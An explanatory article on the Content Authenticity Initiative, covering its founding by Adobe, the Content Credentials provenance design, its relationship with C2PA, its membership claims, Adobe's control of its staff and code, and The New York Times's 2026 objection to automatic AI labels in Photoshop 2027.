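# The Content Authenticity Initiative: its members, its leaders and its place inside Adobe

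## What is the Content Authenticity Initiative, and how did it begin?

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a community of companies, news organisations, non-profits and individuals that promotes Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a photo, video or other file came from and how it has changed. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced the initiative in November 2019 with The New York Times Company and Twitter. An Adobe team leads it. Membership is free, and developers can use the team's open-source software to build Content Credentials into their own products, according to the CAI's *How it works*.

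The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body separate from the CAI, has written the technical specification for Content Credentials since 2021. People often confuse the two, and IPTC (2026), the council that sets technical standards for the news industry, explains the difference to newsrooms: "C2PA writes the standard, CAI promotes it and builds tools for it." The CAI's founders originally meant to develop the standard themselves and worked on it for about fifteen months.

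### One photograph, from camera to news site

Provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and what people did to it afterwards. Photo files have carried some of it for decades, in metadata fields for the date, the camera and the photographer's name. In August 2020, Andy Parsons, the CAI's director at Adobe, complained in *CAI Achieves Milestone* that this metadata is easy to corrupt and that most files have lost it by the time they appear online.

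Content Credentials protect such information with a cryptographic signature. *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, the 2020 white paper by Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues that laid out the method, describes how the system handles a news photograph. A photojournalist switches the feature on in a camera or phone and takes a picture. The device records statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the time, the place and the camera model. It then computes a hash for each assertion and for the image itself. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. The device gathers the hashes into a "claim" and signs it with a private key.

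The photographer then opens the picture in an editing program, lightens it and adds a caption. The program records these changes as new assertions and signs a new claim, which points back to the camera's. At the newspaper, a photo editor checks the chain so far, crops the picture and adds another link. The paper's publishing system carries the chain to the website, where a reader can click an icon to see who took the picture, when, and what has happened to it since. If someone changes the pixels without signing a new claim, the hashes no longer match and the check fails.

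The key usually belongs to a toolmaker or an organisation, such as Truepic or the BBC. It signs on behalf of the person doing the work, so photographers can stay anonymous. Readers depend on a "trust list" of approved signers.

A valid credential shows that a file's recorded history is intact and was signed by an approved signer, but not that the picture is true. A photographer can stage a scene, or a website can put a false caption under a genuine picture, and the record will still pass every check. Rosenthol and colleagues wanted the icon to indicate only that the data was present and verified, and C2PA still declines to judge whether provenance data is true. The white paper also acknowledges that a malicious user could strip out the whole record and sign a new one as the supposed originator, or photograph a screen. It suggests watermarks, trusted timestamps and depth maps as partial remedies,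 not guarantees.

### The announcement at Adobe MAX

Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief product officer, presented the CAI on 4 November 2019 in Los Angeles at Adobe MAX, the company's conference for creative professionals. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) gave the initiative's purpose as developing "an industry standard for digital content attribution". The founders used "attribution" to cover credit for the creator as well as the history of edits, and most people in the field now call both together provenance.

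Adobe contributed nearly all of the concrete work. It had a technical team working on the architecture, and it showed a prototype inside Photoshop at the conference. Its joint press release with its two partners (Adobe, 2019) described an opt-in system in which creators and publishers would choose which files carried attribution data. Marc Lavallee, head of research and development at The New York Times Company, said that creators, publishers and platforms would all be needed to fight misinformation, and that the initiative would lay the groundwork through open standards. Del Harvey, Twitter's vice president for trust and safety, said that the company hoped to find new ways to support its existing efforts. Neither promised to show attribution data to readers or users, but the three companies jointly committed to holding a summit and teaching the public how to judge digital media.

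PhotoShelter's *Adobe Wants to Help Authenticate Your Photos. What Should Photographers Think?* (2019) set out photographers' reasons for doubt within weeks. Metadata standards for crediting photographers already existed, but social media platforms stripped the metadata out. Leading newspapers already vetted and credited their pictures, so the Times's participation added little. Twitter's support mattered more, but the project would probably fail without Facebook and Instagram. Adobe also hadn't made clear whether its priority was crediting artists or authenticating news.

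The point about stripping still holds. The white paper later assumed that the record would survive when a platform compressed or cropped a picture. But in July 2026, IPTC reported that LinkedIn, one of the few sites to display a Content Credentials icon, removes the underlying record from the image it shows.

### From the summit to the white paper

Adobe held the promised summit in January 2020 at its headquarters in San Jose, with The New York Times Company and Twitter as co-sponsors. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI Symposium 2023* (2023) lists 59 organisations at that first gathering and gives media literacy, context and intent as its main themes. The public did not yet have generative AI tools. In GetReal Security's *Today’s Fight Against Malicious Digital Media* (2025), a participant remembered a small meeting that ended with a roadmap for authenticating content at the moment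 of recording or creation, with signed metadata, robust watermarks and digital signatures. The participant left San Jose convinced that the idea would fail, and was glad five years later to have been wrong.

A working group turned the ideas into a design, which the CAI published as a white paper in August 2020. Three of its eleven authors worked for Adobe. The other eight came from the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft, The New York Times Company, the photo-verification company Truepic, the human-rights organisation WITNESS, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford's Center for Blockchain Research. Parsons credited eleven further contributors, six of them from Adobe. Twitter, one of the three founders, had one contributor and no authors, although the CAI's year-end review, *Restoring Trust in the Age of (Dis)Information* (2020), lists Twitter among the co-authors' employers.

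The initiative chose provenance over detecting fakes because it expected detection to remain an arms race. Parsons (2020), in *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, a talk to photo-metadata specialists that October, pointed out that entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest, had reached only 65% accuracy. Provenance is less technically demanding because honest creators supply the evidence themselves, but it is also less effective against dishonest creators, who can decline to take part.

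The white paper set out a plan for the organisation as well as the chain of assertions and claims. Rosenthol and colleagues wrote that the CAI's initial mission was to develop the industry standard. Working groups open to any interested organisation or individual would write the detailed specifications, and the CAI's members would establish the trust list. If the plan had held, the CAI would have both written the standard and decided whose signatures to trust.

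WITNESS works with people who film human-rights abuses. They often need to prove that their footage is real, and they may be in danger if the file identifies them. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* assessed the white paper, which WITNESS had co-written, against questions from the organisation's earlier research. WITNESS asked who needs anonymity, who might be shut out because they lack the right phone or a good connection, who will now have to prove that a video is real, and what happens if viewers take a tick to mean that a video is true.

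The design gave WITNESS much of what it wanted on privacy. It does not require anyone to attach an identity to a file. A user can redact a sensitive assertion, such as a location, and the record then shows that an assertion of that type was removed, while the rest stays verifiable. The paper also adopts the principle that reviewers must examine every specification for possible misuse and for harm to vulnerable groups.

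Nobody had yet settled who would govern the trust list, and WITNESS insisted that the list include global, open-source and non-commercial projects. WITNESS also wanted outsiders to be able to audit the tools, so that governments could not use them for censorship or companies for data harvesting, but it found no provision for this in the paper. It asked that human-rights groups and marginalised people gain a larger say in decisions as the work went on. Even the privacy provisions have been slow to reach users. In its 2026 guide, IPTC warned that redaction did not yet work well across all tools, and it advised publishers to remove the entire incoming record and sign a new one with only the facts they were willing to attest to.

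### The first test photographs

On 20 October 2020, Adobe promised selected customers a preview of a new tool in Photoshop and in Behance, its portfolio site (*The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance*, 2020). The tool would attach the author's name, the location and the edit history to a photo. Adobe told artists that credit on a widely shared image would bring them work. Vanian (2020), in *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes*, presented the same tool as a way for newspapers to vouch for their pictures, and quoted Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, on the threat media companies saw to their business. A year on, PhotoShelter's question about which goal came first still had no firm answer.

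The design also needed a camera, and in October Truepic announced a prototype phone, built on a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip, with a "secure" mode in its camera app. In that mode, the phone used tamper-resistant hardware to seal the pixels, date and time, location and a 3D depth map into the file at the moment of capture. The depth map helps expose a photograph of a photograph, one of the problems the white paper had left unsolved.

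On 15 November 2020 the photojournalist Sara Naomi Lewkowicz used a prototype to photograph the dancer Maresa D'Amore-Morrison in New York. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) published the pictures on its website in *Secure Mode Enabled*. Visitors could click an icon on each picture to see who had taken it, where, when and with which device, and could compare versions from before and after the Photoshop edits. At an online event on 8 December the team presented them as the first photographs to pass through the complete system, from capture through editing to publication.

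The trial showed that the parts worked together. It involved only one photographer, a prototype phone and the CAI's own web page, so it could not show what would happen to the record on sites the partners did not control. Starling Lab, a research group with a base at Stanford, ran a less controlled test around the US presidential transition that winter. The lab used Adobe's early specifications and a private beta of Photoshop in the field, and built on prototypes it had already used with Reuters.

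### The handover to C2PA

Adobe already had a larger organisation in mind. In his October talk, Parsons announced "a true CAI consortium" with a charter, open membership and, initially, four to six working groups. In December the team was still drafting specifications. It invited applications for membership and said in its year-end review that it would keep developing standards in the new year.

Microsoft and several broadcasters had meanwhile been working on a similar problem. In an account for Microsoft (2021), Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, says he gathered colleagues in early 2019, after the World Economic Forum in Davos, to design a way of authenticating media from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. Microsoft then set up Project Origin with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times to bring provenance to news. Horvitz dates the project's start to 2020,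 while C2PA gives 2019.

In the design Origin tested, a broadcaster signs a digital fingerprint of a finished video at publication, and a ledger stores the fingerprint and signature. When someone plays the video, the browser or player checks the ledger and shows whether the content is certified. The CAI's design starts earlier, with the camera or the artist, and records edits along the way.

Lavallee, Jatin Aythora of the BBC, Bruce MacCormack of CBC/Radio-Canada and Paul England of Microsoft all belonged to the group from which Origin grew, and they also co-wrote the CAI's white paper. With two rival specifications, camera makers and platforms would have had to choose one or support both. That is probably why the later consortium did not take the CAI's name.

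On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic launched the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) under the legal umbrella of the Joint Development Foundation, an affiliate of the Linux Foundation. As IPTC later noted, C2PA would unify the technical specifications, with requirements from both the CAI and Project Origin. The two projects would continue their work on adoption, prototyping and education in their own communities. The New York Times Company was not among C2PA's six founders, and C2PA did not announce that Twitter had joined until May, so Adobe was the only company to help found both the CAI and C2PA.

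The CAI's new role was clear by September, when C2PA released its first draft specification. In *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021), the CAI recalled that an open standard had been one of its three aims in 2019, alongside practical implementation and advocacy. It now credited the draft to an independent organisation, urged its members to read and comment on it, and promised them events, open-source resources and products based on the specification.

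## Who are the members, and what do the membership figures count?

The Content Authenticity Initiative claimed more than 6,000 members in its New Year message, *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. No later published figure is higher. The members range from the Associated Press to The Phoblographer, a photography site that announced its own membership. Joining takes only a free application, and the total counts members whether or not they use Content Credentials. The published totals don't separate organisations from individuals.

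### What joining involves

On the short application form on the CAI's *Membership* page, individuals enter "N/A" for the organisation's name, and every applicant accepts a code of conduct and six terms. Members get CAI materials before the public does and can attend quarterly members-only meetings. On its page *Our members*, the CAI also promises them support with prototypes. In return, members let the CAI use their names and logos to identify them as members. Under one of the terms, nothing a member discloses in a meeting, message or submission is confidential, even if it is marked confidential.

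Under the membership terms, members pay no dues and have no vote on the CAI's leaders or plans. They do not have to adopt Content Credentials, write code or attend meetings. Membership does not expire, so an organisation that joined in 2021 and then lost interest may well still be in the total. The CAI's milestone posts do not include figures for departures.

### How the total grew

Adobe and the CAI published most of the totals in the table below and probably supplied the rest. Adobe gave the earliest totals in its 2021 corporate responsibility report. The next comes from the Online News Association's *Content Authenticity Initiative*, a notice about a supporter of its 2022 conference. The CAI then announced membership milestones in *Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*, *4,000 members* and *5,000 members* (2025).

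Other sources give membership totals for the gaps between those posts. Parsons (2023) gave senators a total in written testimony, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. *Adobe Announces Content Authenticity Initiative Expansions To Counter Deep Fakes*, an article in the Australian trade magazine B&T, gives the figure for March 2024. Adobe published more totals in a blog post, *Authenticity in the age of AI*, and in a press release announcing a new app (Adobe, 2024). The last total is in *Report March 2026* (2026), Adobe's filing under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

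| Date | Members claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 3 (the founders) | Adobe, responsibility report |
| End of 2021 | over 650 | Adobe, responsibility report |
| 2022 | over 750 | Online News Association, conference notice |
| November 2022 | over 800 | Online News Association, directory entry |
| April 2023 | 1,000 | Content Authenticity Initiative |
| 8 November 2023 | more than 2,000 | Parsons, Senate testimony |
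| Late March 2024 | over 2,500 | B&T |
| 18 September 2024 | over 3,300 | Adobe, blog post |
| 8 October 2024 | over 3,700 | Adobe, press release |
| Late 2024 | over 4,000 | Content Authenticity Initiative |
| Mid-2025 | 5,000 | Content Authenticity Initiative |
| New Year 2026 | more than 6,000 | Content Authenticity Initiative |
| March 2026 | more than 5,500 | Adobe, EU filing |

The CAI gained about 24 members a month from its founding to April 2023, and about 150 a month from then to New Year 2026. These rates are approximate because the membership totals are round numbers, but rounding can't explain a sixfold increase.

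The CAI's membership grew faster after November 2022. It had added about 150 members since the end of 2021, or fewer than 15 a month. It added another 200 by April 2023, and had doubled to 2,000 by that November. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Adobe announced Firefly, its own image generator, in March 2023.

The CAI has explained the growth in different ways. In its post on reaching 1,000 members, it linked the milestone to generative AI, which had "broken through as a creative technology". At New Year 2026 it denied that the growth came from "hype, regulation, or any single technology shift" and attributed it to the problem being real and shared worldwide. But the problem was already real in 2022, when few were joining. In the same New Year message, the CAI also called generative AI a catalyst for provenance, an explanation that fits the dates better.

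Adobe's marketing may account for part of the rise. Firefly attached a Content Credential to everything it produced, and Adobe said in a May 2023 press release that the service had generated more than 70 million images in its first month. The release also listed Universal Music Group and two AI companies, Stability AI and Spawning.ai, as new CAI members.

In autumn 2024, just before the Adobe MAX conference, the claimed total rose by 400 in under three weeks, about four times the usual pace. That could reflect a recruiting drive, or Adobe may have been updating an old figure. Old figures do stay in use. Futurum Group's *Generative AI Spurs Adobe’s Investment In Digital Content Transparency* quotes a post from late January 2024 in which Parsons still gave 2,000 members, eleven weeks after his Senate testimony.

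Regulation had a less visible effect on membership. Membership grew at almost the same rate after October 2024 as in the eighteen months before, although the CAI wrote that AI transparency rules had "undeniably accelerated awareness and adoption in 2025". Growth from 4,000 to 5,000 members took eight months, or about 125 new members a month. This was slightly slower than before, but the CAI presented its 5,000th member as a sign of how fast the movement was accelerating.

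### Conflicting claims in early 2026

In its March 2026 filing, Adobe said the CAI had more than 5,500 members, although the CAI had already claimed more than 6,000. Both statements can strictly be true, but most likely Adobe had not updated the sentence. It had used nearly the same wording in its March 2025 filing, with "more than 4,000 members". The CAI's own members page has also been out of date. It still showed "over 4,000" in September 2025, after the announcement of 5,000 members, and by summer 2026 the figure had only been raised to 5,000.

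When C2PA announced a new version of its specification in February 2026, it made the much bolder claim that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials" (C2PA, 2026). Slides that Adobe used in 2025 listed more than 200 members for C2PA and more than 5,000 for the CAI, so nearly all of the 6,000 must be CAI members, who can join without ever signing a file. C2PA's claim would be true only if almost all of them, including individuals, had used Content Credentials. C2PA offered no evidence of that, and the CAI had claimed only that they were members.

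### The member directory

In September 2026 the CAI's public member directory listed 1,053 entries. That is at most 17.6% of the 6,000 members the CAI claims, or about 19% of the 5,500 in Adobe's filing. The directory covers organisations and those members who chose to set up a public profile. The 5,000 or so missing members probably include most of the individuals and the organisations that never made a profile. Every applicant agrees to let the CAI identify them as a member, so a lack of permission can't explain why they are missing.

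Outsiders can therefore name fewer than one member in five. The CAI listed creators, media organisations, technology companies, camera and smartphone makers, academics and NGOs in its post about having 4,000 members, but gave no numbers for any group. The account below relies on the members that Adobe and the CAI have chosen to publicise, which are mostly large and well known.

### News organisations

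The Associated Press joined when the CAI's membership had just passed 700, so probably in late 2021 or 2022. Santiago Lyon, the CAI's head of advocacy and education and a former AP director of photography, welcomed the agency on the CAI's behalf in *The Associated Press Joins the Content Authenticity Initiative*. David Ake, his successor at the AP, said the agency wanted to combat misinformation around photojournalism. In 2023 the AP worked with Sony on a field test in which photojournalists used cameras that signed their pictures. The test followed the record through editing to publication.

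The Content Authenticity Initiative says the Chilean news organisation BioBioChile was the first in the world to put Content Credentials on a live news website. The initiative showed the system at its December 2023 symposium. Reporters took pictures with Truepic's mobile app, and Pixelstream supplied the image editor and delivery network. By March 2024, BBC News had begun embedding credentials in its images, and Agence France-Presse was working with Nikon to test the camera maker's provenance feature in practice.

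Other news organisations moved more slowly. In late 2024 the CAI wrote that the Associated Press, the BBC, The New York Times and The Times of India were "working together to understand and implement Content Credentials". The New York Times Company had belonged to the initiative for five years by then.

### Camera makers

Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials built in, the M11-P, in 2023, followed by the M11-D in September 2024 and the SL3-S in January 2025. Nikon and Canon were members by November 2023. Nikon demonstrated the technology in its Z 9 camera that December, and The Phoblographer reported that it later planned to add it to the Z6III through a firmware update. Canon was still working on building the technology into its cameras in late 2024. Fujifilm joined the CAI and C2PA in May 2024 and promised support in its GFX and X series. Panasonic joined the CAI in April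 2025, but the CAI's announcement named no Panasonic camera that could sign a picture.

Adobe announced in September 2024 that more than 90% of digital camera makers had committed to Content Credentials. It counted Sony, Canon, Nikon, Leica and Fujifilm as members of "either the CAI and/or C2PA". A month later, in *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024), Adobe counted all of the "Big Five" manufacturers among the CAI's 3,700 members. In a 2025 post, the CAI called Sony a C2PA steering committee member but did not name it among the camera makers that had joined the CAI. It is unclear whether Sony is a CAI member.

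Few of these commitments had reached readers by mid-2025. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) complained that "basically no photos published online" carried the metadata. The columnist blamed the CAI and its members for concentrating on labelling AI images instead of getting credentials onto new photographs. This was the columnist's impression rather than a measurement, but the CAI had acknowledged the same emphasis in late 2024, when it wrote that Adobe, Meta, LinkedIn, OpenAI, YouTube and others had begun using Content Credentials "primarily to detect or label AI-generated material".

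### Technology companies and platforms

In testimony in November 2023, Parsons named Nvidia, Qualcomm and Microsoft among the members. The month before, Qualcomm had announced a phone chip that worked with Truepic's software to support Content Credentials in cameras. Microsoft used Content Credentials to label every image from its Bing Image Creator.

The accounting firm PwC, the advertising group WPP, the software maker Autodesk and NBCUniversal News Group joined in March 2024. They planned to support Content Credentials, though the membership terms did not require it. Parsons said in ZDNET's *What are Content Credentials?* that the technology problem was solved and that adoption was "the next hardest thing to solve".

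TikTok joined both the CAI and C2PA on 9 May 2024 and began reading Content Credentials on uploaded images and videos that day, so that it could label AI-generated ones automatically (TikTok, 2024). It also promised to attach credentials to its own content and keep them on downloaded files. In July 2026 TikTok moved up to C2PA's steering committee, and C2PA (2026) announced that the platform had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That figure combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools, and C2PA didn't give the share that came from Content Credentials.

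TikTok also failed to label some AI-generated images. IPTC described a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some Meta AI images as AI-generated, but TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube did not. Meta had marked those images with an older kind of metadata, which the other three platforms apparently did not check.

Many of the companies named in the CAI's milestone posts may not be CAI members. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024. The CAI celebrated Google's Pixel 10 phone, Samsung's Galaxy S25 and the delivery network Cloudflare as signs of progress, without saying whether the three companies were members. Companies can adopt Content Credentials without joining the CAI, which is another reason the membership total is a poor guide to adoption.

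### Non-profits

The CAI regularly says its members include NGOs but seldom names one. In a January release, C2PA (2022) listed WITNESS, which co-wrote the 2020 white paper, as a C2PA member, but the CAI's published lists of prominent members don't include it. WITNESS took part in the CAI's December 2023 symposium. Nathan Freitas of the Guardian Project, which builds privacy software, helped run a session there on identity, and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a child-protection group, helped run one on AI image abuse. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI spoke about public policy. These groups may have come as guests, so taking part doesn't prove membership.

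WITNESS has done some of its most substantial work within C2PA. It took part in C2PA's assessment of possible harms and misuse, which it described in December 2021 and later cited in testimony to a US Senate committee. It has also remained a critic of C2PA. In August 2026, in *c2pa*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick recounted a scenario from a WITNESS report on privacy. A documentary filmmaker's distributors require her to use editing software with C2PA built in, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the provenance data might reveal who she is. The CAI's founding design let people leave their identity out of a file, but that option protects her only if she knows what her software has recorded.

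### Twitter after 2022

Twitter co-founded the CAI and was on C2PA's member list in January 2022, nine months before Elon Musk bought the company. Twitter, now called X, withdrew after the takeover, according to AIChief, a news site retelling an article from The Verge. Parsons confirmed that X was not involved with C2PA. AIChief wrongly calls Twitter a founder of C2PA and gives no date for the withdrawal.

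The CAI's position is less clear. Parsons did not include X among the members he named to the Senate in November 2023, and the CAI's later milestone posts don't name it as a member. X has almost certainly stopped taking part, but neither side appears to have announced a formal departure. Membership has no dues or expiry date, so X could have stopped taking part without resigning.

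## Who runs the initiative, and who pays for it?

Adobe runs the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) and pays the people who work on it. The CAI has its own name, website and members, but it does not appear to be a separate legal entity. Adobe's general terms of use govern the CAI's website, and the CAI has no publicly known board, budget or accounts. Members have no vote, so Adobe could expand the team or close it without asking them.

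### Staff and money

Adobe's *Report March 2025* (2025), a filing under the EU's disinformation code, gives the most useful public description of the staff. Adobe wrote that it had "a team of full-time employees dedicated to working on provenance". The team included engineers who help develop and maintain open-source tools, user-experience designers, and a group that handles advocacy and education, supports adoption and builds the community worldwide. Adobe did not call this the CAI team, but the duties match the CAI's closely. Staff from Adobe's communications and policy departments also helped C2PA with external relations.

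Adobe gave no headcount or cost. The code commits its signatories to "adequate financial and human resources", but under that heading Adobe described only an internal "Tiger Team", which meets under the general counsel to discuss how to carry out the code. So outsiders can't tell whether Adobe spends a lot or very little on provenance work.

Other organisations contribute work. Pixelstream, which supplied BioBioChile's image editor, helped the CAI build a course for developers, and C2PA and IPTC helped organise the CAI's 2025 summit. It is unclear whether any of them also contributed money. No member is obliged to take over if Adobe withdraws its staff.

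### The people in charge

Andy Parsons has worked on the initiative since early 2020. In *Welcome Andy Parsons*, a post from the month after the San Jose summit, he introduced himself as the CAI's head of engineering, although the headline called him its director. He had previously founded companies and run engineering teams, according to Adobe's staff biography, *Andy Parsons*, which gives his later title as senior director. By May 2026 he was Adobe's "Global Head of Content Authenticity", according to *Andy Parsons (Adobe/C2PA)*, a speaker's page from the picture-agency association CEPIC. The title does not mention the CAI, so Adobe may now treat the initiative as one part of a wider job, though a job title is weak evidence.

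In his 2020 post, Parsons argued that online trust rests on education, detection and attribution, and that the CAI would concentrate on attribution. He defended photo editing, creative changes to video, and satire. He thought intent mattered, and wanted people to see the chain of changes to a file so that they could judge the intent for themselves. His written statement to the US Senate forum in November 2023, which made the case for provenance, identified him as both the CAI's senior director and an Adobe employee. Adobe had begun offering an image generator that year.

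Santiago Lyon, the CAI's head of advocacy and education, photographed wars for Reuters and the Associated Press between 1989 and 1999, then ran the AP's photography until 2016. The AP won three Pulitzer Prizes for photography under him, according to ISOJ's *Santiago Lyon*, a biography from an online-journalism symposium where he spoke about synthetic media in 2025. He also teaches at the International Center of Photography in New York. His background helps the CAI with news organisations because he has done the job of the photo editors he needs to persuade. CreativePro's *Santiago Lyon*, a speaker's page for an event in April 2026, still listed him in the same post.

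The first Adobe executives to sponsor the initiative were Scott Belsky, who announced it, and Dana Rao, then the general counsel, who argued for it in the press. Belsky has left Adobe for the film company A24, where he is a partner, but he returned to discuss provenance on stage at the 2025 summit. Adobe has not made clear which senior executive is now responsible for the team.

Adobe also has a new chief executive, Anil Chakravarthy, who succeeded Shantanu Narayen on 1 December. Adobe (2026) announced the change in September, with Narayen to become executive chair, and did not mention the CAI. In the first week of December it was too early to see any effect on the team. Chakravarthy previously ran Adobe's software business for corporate marketing, so he has at least some experience of selling to the large brands that Adobe now wants as customers for provenance.

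### Courses and a summit

Much of the team's work is teaching and persuasion. In 2025 it launched a developer course of short lessons on how to add Content Credentials to a product. In its New Year message, the Content Authenticity Initiative said the course was as important as any technical release, because adoption starts with developers and they had lacked a clear, practical guide.

The team also brings competitors together. On 4 June 2025 it gathered 220 people at Cornell Tech in New York, two years after a similar meeting at Stanford. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reflecting on the 2025 Content Authenticity Summit at Cornell Tech* (2025) describes the event. Coleen Jose, the CAI's community lead, asked speakers from Nikon, Agence France-Presse and the watermarking company Imatag what was holding newsrooms back. Speakers from Meta, LinkedIn and the advertising group Publicis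 gave short talks, and Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI surveyed provenance policy around the world. The CAI, Google and the Digital Governance Institute led one of the afternoon's eight parallel discussions, on a programme C2PA was about to start for checking whether products follow its specification.

The CAI hosted the event, and its account includes little disagreement. It mentions "big questions" about legal frameworks and user trust but doesn't say who disagreed with whom. Taking part also didn't commit anyone to much. A LinkedIn product manager spoke about the site's progress with Content Credentials, but IPTC found the site still stripping out records thirteen months later.

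### Who controls the code

The team publishes its software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The core library, c2pa-rs, reads, writes and checks Content Credentials. A command-line tool and versions for several programming languages build on it. Adobe employees do nearly all the development.

The library is available under either of two standard open-source licences, MIT or Apache 2.0. Both allow anyone to use the code, change it or sell a product that contains it without paying Adobe or asking permission, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. If Adobe stopped work on the library, or took it in a direction that other companies disliked, those companies could copy the latest public version and continue from there.

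Adobe has more power over its own copy of the code. An outside programmer who wants to add a feature or fix a fault must accept Adobe's contributor licence agreement, which gives Adobe permission to redistribute the contribution. Adobe's staff then decide whether to include it. Most software companies that publish open-source code use similar terms. But CAI membership gives no extra say over the code, and a large company that disagreed with Adobe would have to maintain a separate version at its own expense.

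The licence lets other organisations build their own tools with c2pa-rs. For example, the news site that published *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) offers readers a file checker built on it. The checker runs in a web browser, verifies the signature and checks whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed. Readers who distrust Adobe can use it instead of Inspect, Adobe's similar but proprietary checker.

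A developer can use the free code to build a signing tool without Adobe's consent, but needs C2PA's acceptance for other people's software to trust the tool's signatures. To be accepted, companies must show through C2PA's Conformance Program, which started in 2025, that their products implement the specification properly. The CAI has compared the program to the certification of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices.

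### Adobe as host and seller

Adobe sells products that become more useful as Content Credentials spread, so each camera maker or platform that the CAI persuades to adopt the credentials makes those products a little more attractive. Photoshop can extend the record that a camera starts. Firefly attaches credentials automatically, which helps Adobe present it as a responsible choice. Adobe also sells a provenance product, Content Authenticity for Enterprise, directly to brands, publishers and institutions that produce media in bulk.

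The CAI's communications mix the two roles. In its New Year message, the CAI devoted a section to the launch of Content Authenticity for Enterprise, praising it for meeting the needs of large organisations and naming no competing service. It also praised Google's Pixel 10 and a Sony video camera, so it does not promote Adobe alone. It ended the message by thanking readers on behalf of everyone working across the CAI, C2PA and CAWG, the working group on creator identity, as if the three were one team.

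In *C2PA and the All Adobe Show* (October 2024), Neal Krawetz, a forensic image analyst who writes the Hacker Factor blog, objected that a movement presenting itself as a broad coalition depends heavily on Adobe. He is largely right about the CAI. Adobe employs the CAI's leaders, writes its code and owns some of the products the CAI advertises. Adobe's people also hold important posts in C2PA and CAWG.

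Adobe's defenders can point to the licences and to other companies' products. In its March 2025 filing, Adobe listed several that had appeared by the time Krawetz wrote. Sony had added Content Credentials to three of its Alpha cameras through firmware updates in spring 2024, OpenAI had added them to DALL·E 3 images, and Amazon had begun attaching them to images from its Titan generator. Adobe cannot switch off Content Credentials in any of these products, and a company can write its own code from C2PA's published specification instead of using the CAI's.

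This is a good answer to the fear that Adobe could block others from using the technology, but it is much weaker evidence that the CAI is independent. Sony and Amazon can sign files without Adobe's permission, but they don't choose the CAI's leaders, approve its spending or decide which products it praises. To be more independent, the CAI would need at least a published budget and some leaders who don't work for Adobe.

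### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

Adobe released Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0) on 10 November 2026. Two weeks later, it emerged that The New York Times, one of the CAI's founders, had emailed its freelance photographers telling them not to use that version, or any later update, on assignments for the paper. *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) names the senders as Meaghan Looram, the paper's head of photography, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the same department.

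The New York Times warned photographers in an email that Photoshop's features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and that this "can result in metadata identifying photographs as AI-generated". The Verge reported the email on 24 November, and Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the report at length. The Times had said in 2025 that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photos, beyond small corrections to make the colour accurate. The Verge called an AI label "a blunt way of describing what happened in post-production" and thought it could make a newspaper lose its readers' trust.

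Times spokesperson Graham James confirmed the rule. Januschewsky (2026) adds in *Photoshop 2027* that the Times presented it as provisional, and that the published extracts do not show whether it covers staff photographers. Adobe had not replied to reporters by 26 November.

Photographers can turn on Content Credentials in Photoshop to record their editing history. Separately, Adobe's apps add C2PA metadata to a file whenever someone uses what the company calls a "qualifying" generative AI tool, and users can't turn this off. Adobe says this metadata may include the app, the AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole file or modified it. Nothing visible appears on the picture, and each website decides whether to show a label.

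Adobe attributes the automatic metadata to new laws, chiefly the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act. The dates support this. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) describes a rollout across its main product lines during August 2026. According to HaystackID's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50*, California's requirements took effect on 2 August and apply to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users, so competitors of that size have the same duties.

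Photoshop users were complaining about unwanted labels months earlier, so the law does not explain everything. In *Will Content Credentials ever be optional*, a thread on Adobe's user forum, one user described deleting every layer of an image, adding a blank white one and still getting the AI label. A volunteer expert replied in April 2026 that the program records only that the file once went to Adobe's servers for AI processing, regardless of what remains in the picture.

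An accurate label of this kind can still mislead readers about a news photograph. Januschewsky gives the example of a photographer who removes a drinks can from a pavement, though The Times would reject that edit anyway because it changes the scene. The crop tool is a harder case. If a photographer drags the frame beyond the edge of the picture, Photoshop may fill the gap with generated pixels, depending on a setting. If the record persists as the forum users describe, a photographer who undoes the crop and starts again could end up with an AI label on a picture that contains no generated pixels.

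Users also can't easily tell which tools to avoid. The Verge suggested that even older features, such as automated selection, may now count as AI. Adobe says only generative tools trigger the metadata and "traditional AI-powered features" do not, so selecting part of a picture should be safe. But Januschewsky looked for a complete list of the tools that trigger it and found none. He could not establish whether Relight, a new feature that adds virtual lamps to a scene, would trigger a label. Publishing a list, or showing a warning before a tool writes the metadata, would be easy for Adobe and would not conflict with its legal duties.

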